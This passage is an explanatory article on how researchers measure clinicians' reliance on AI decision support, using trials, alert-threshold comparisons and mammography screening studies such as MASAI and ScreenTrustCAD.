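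*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool in the same network. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, and the adjusted difference was not significant. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have used the tool recently.

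An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Even if a silent control group supplied another 42 bad alerts, the estimated effect of bad advice would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Clinicians followed 20% of the 1,000 alerts fully and 57% partly, so a yes-or-no measure of reliance would be either 20% or 77%, depending on whether researchers counted partial use.

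Randomising whether advice is displayed measures the effect of making it available, which may be small if nobody looks at it. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, researchers randomly chose which of 76 kidney transplant patients would have their records show an AI estimate of their risk of losing the transplant. Similar shares of the two groups (39% and 40%) reported discussing what to do if the transplant failed, but feedback from users suggested few had used the tool much.

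### Patients just above and below an alert threshold

Some hospital software sends an alert only when a patient's risk score passes a threshold, so patients just above the threshold can be compared with patients just below it, who had no alert. This comparison is usually unavailable in court, where some recommendation is usually made for defendants on both sides of a threshold.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital. Software calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, the software sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers compared about 950 patients whose highest scores were within seven points of the threshold. They estimated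 that the alert reduced the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

The same comparison on scores that staff never saw showed no significant difference, which supports the design. But the result depends on how many patients the researchers include, and the interval contains zero when they include patients more than nine points from the threshold. Gallo and colleagues also stress that they measured the combined effect of the alert, meeting and checklist. Emergency calls and transfers are staff decisions, so a fall in either could mean that fewer patients deteriorated or that staff handled more deteriorating patients on the ward. To measure reliance, researchers would need to record a decision that the alert recommends, such as whether the doctor and nurse met.

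Researchers could apply the design to pulmonary embolism if the developer stored the numerical score behind each yes-or-no finding. The result would apply only to borderline scans, but the AI probably makes many of its mistakes on those.

### Trials that replace a whole workflow

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and may hold a conference to reach a final decision. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists also saw the AI's output as decision support.

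According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI-supported procedure detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference was not significant.

These are the right figures for a programme deciding whether to adopt the whole procedure. They do not measure how often the AI's output changed a radiologist's decision, because the trial also changed how many people read each mammogram. Radiologists may have found more cancers because they had more time for suspicious mammograms, even if the output never changed how they read a mammogram. To isolate the effect of advice, researchers would keep the reading rules the same and randomly hide the decision support on some mammograms.

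*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that preserved the unaided decisions. The AI acted as a third reader, and the two radiologists did not see its results. Mammograms with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. The study therefore has two unaided readings and a stored AI result for each mammogram, the baseline that most hospitals lack. Researchers could compare those readings with the conference's decisions to study the AI's influence at that stage, although some changes would come from the discussion itself.
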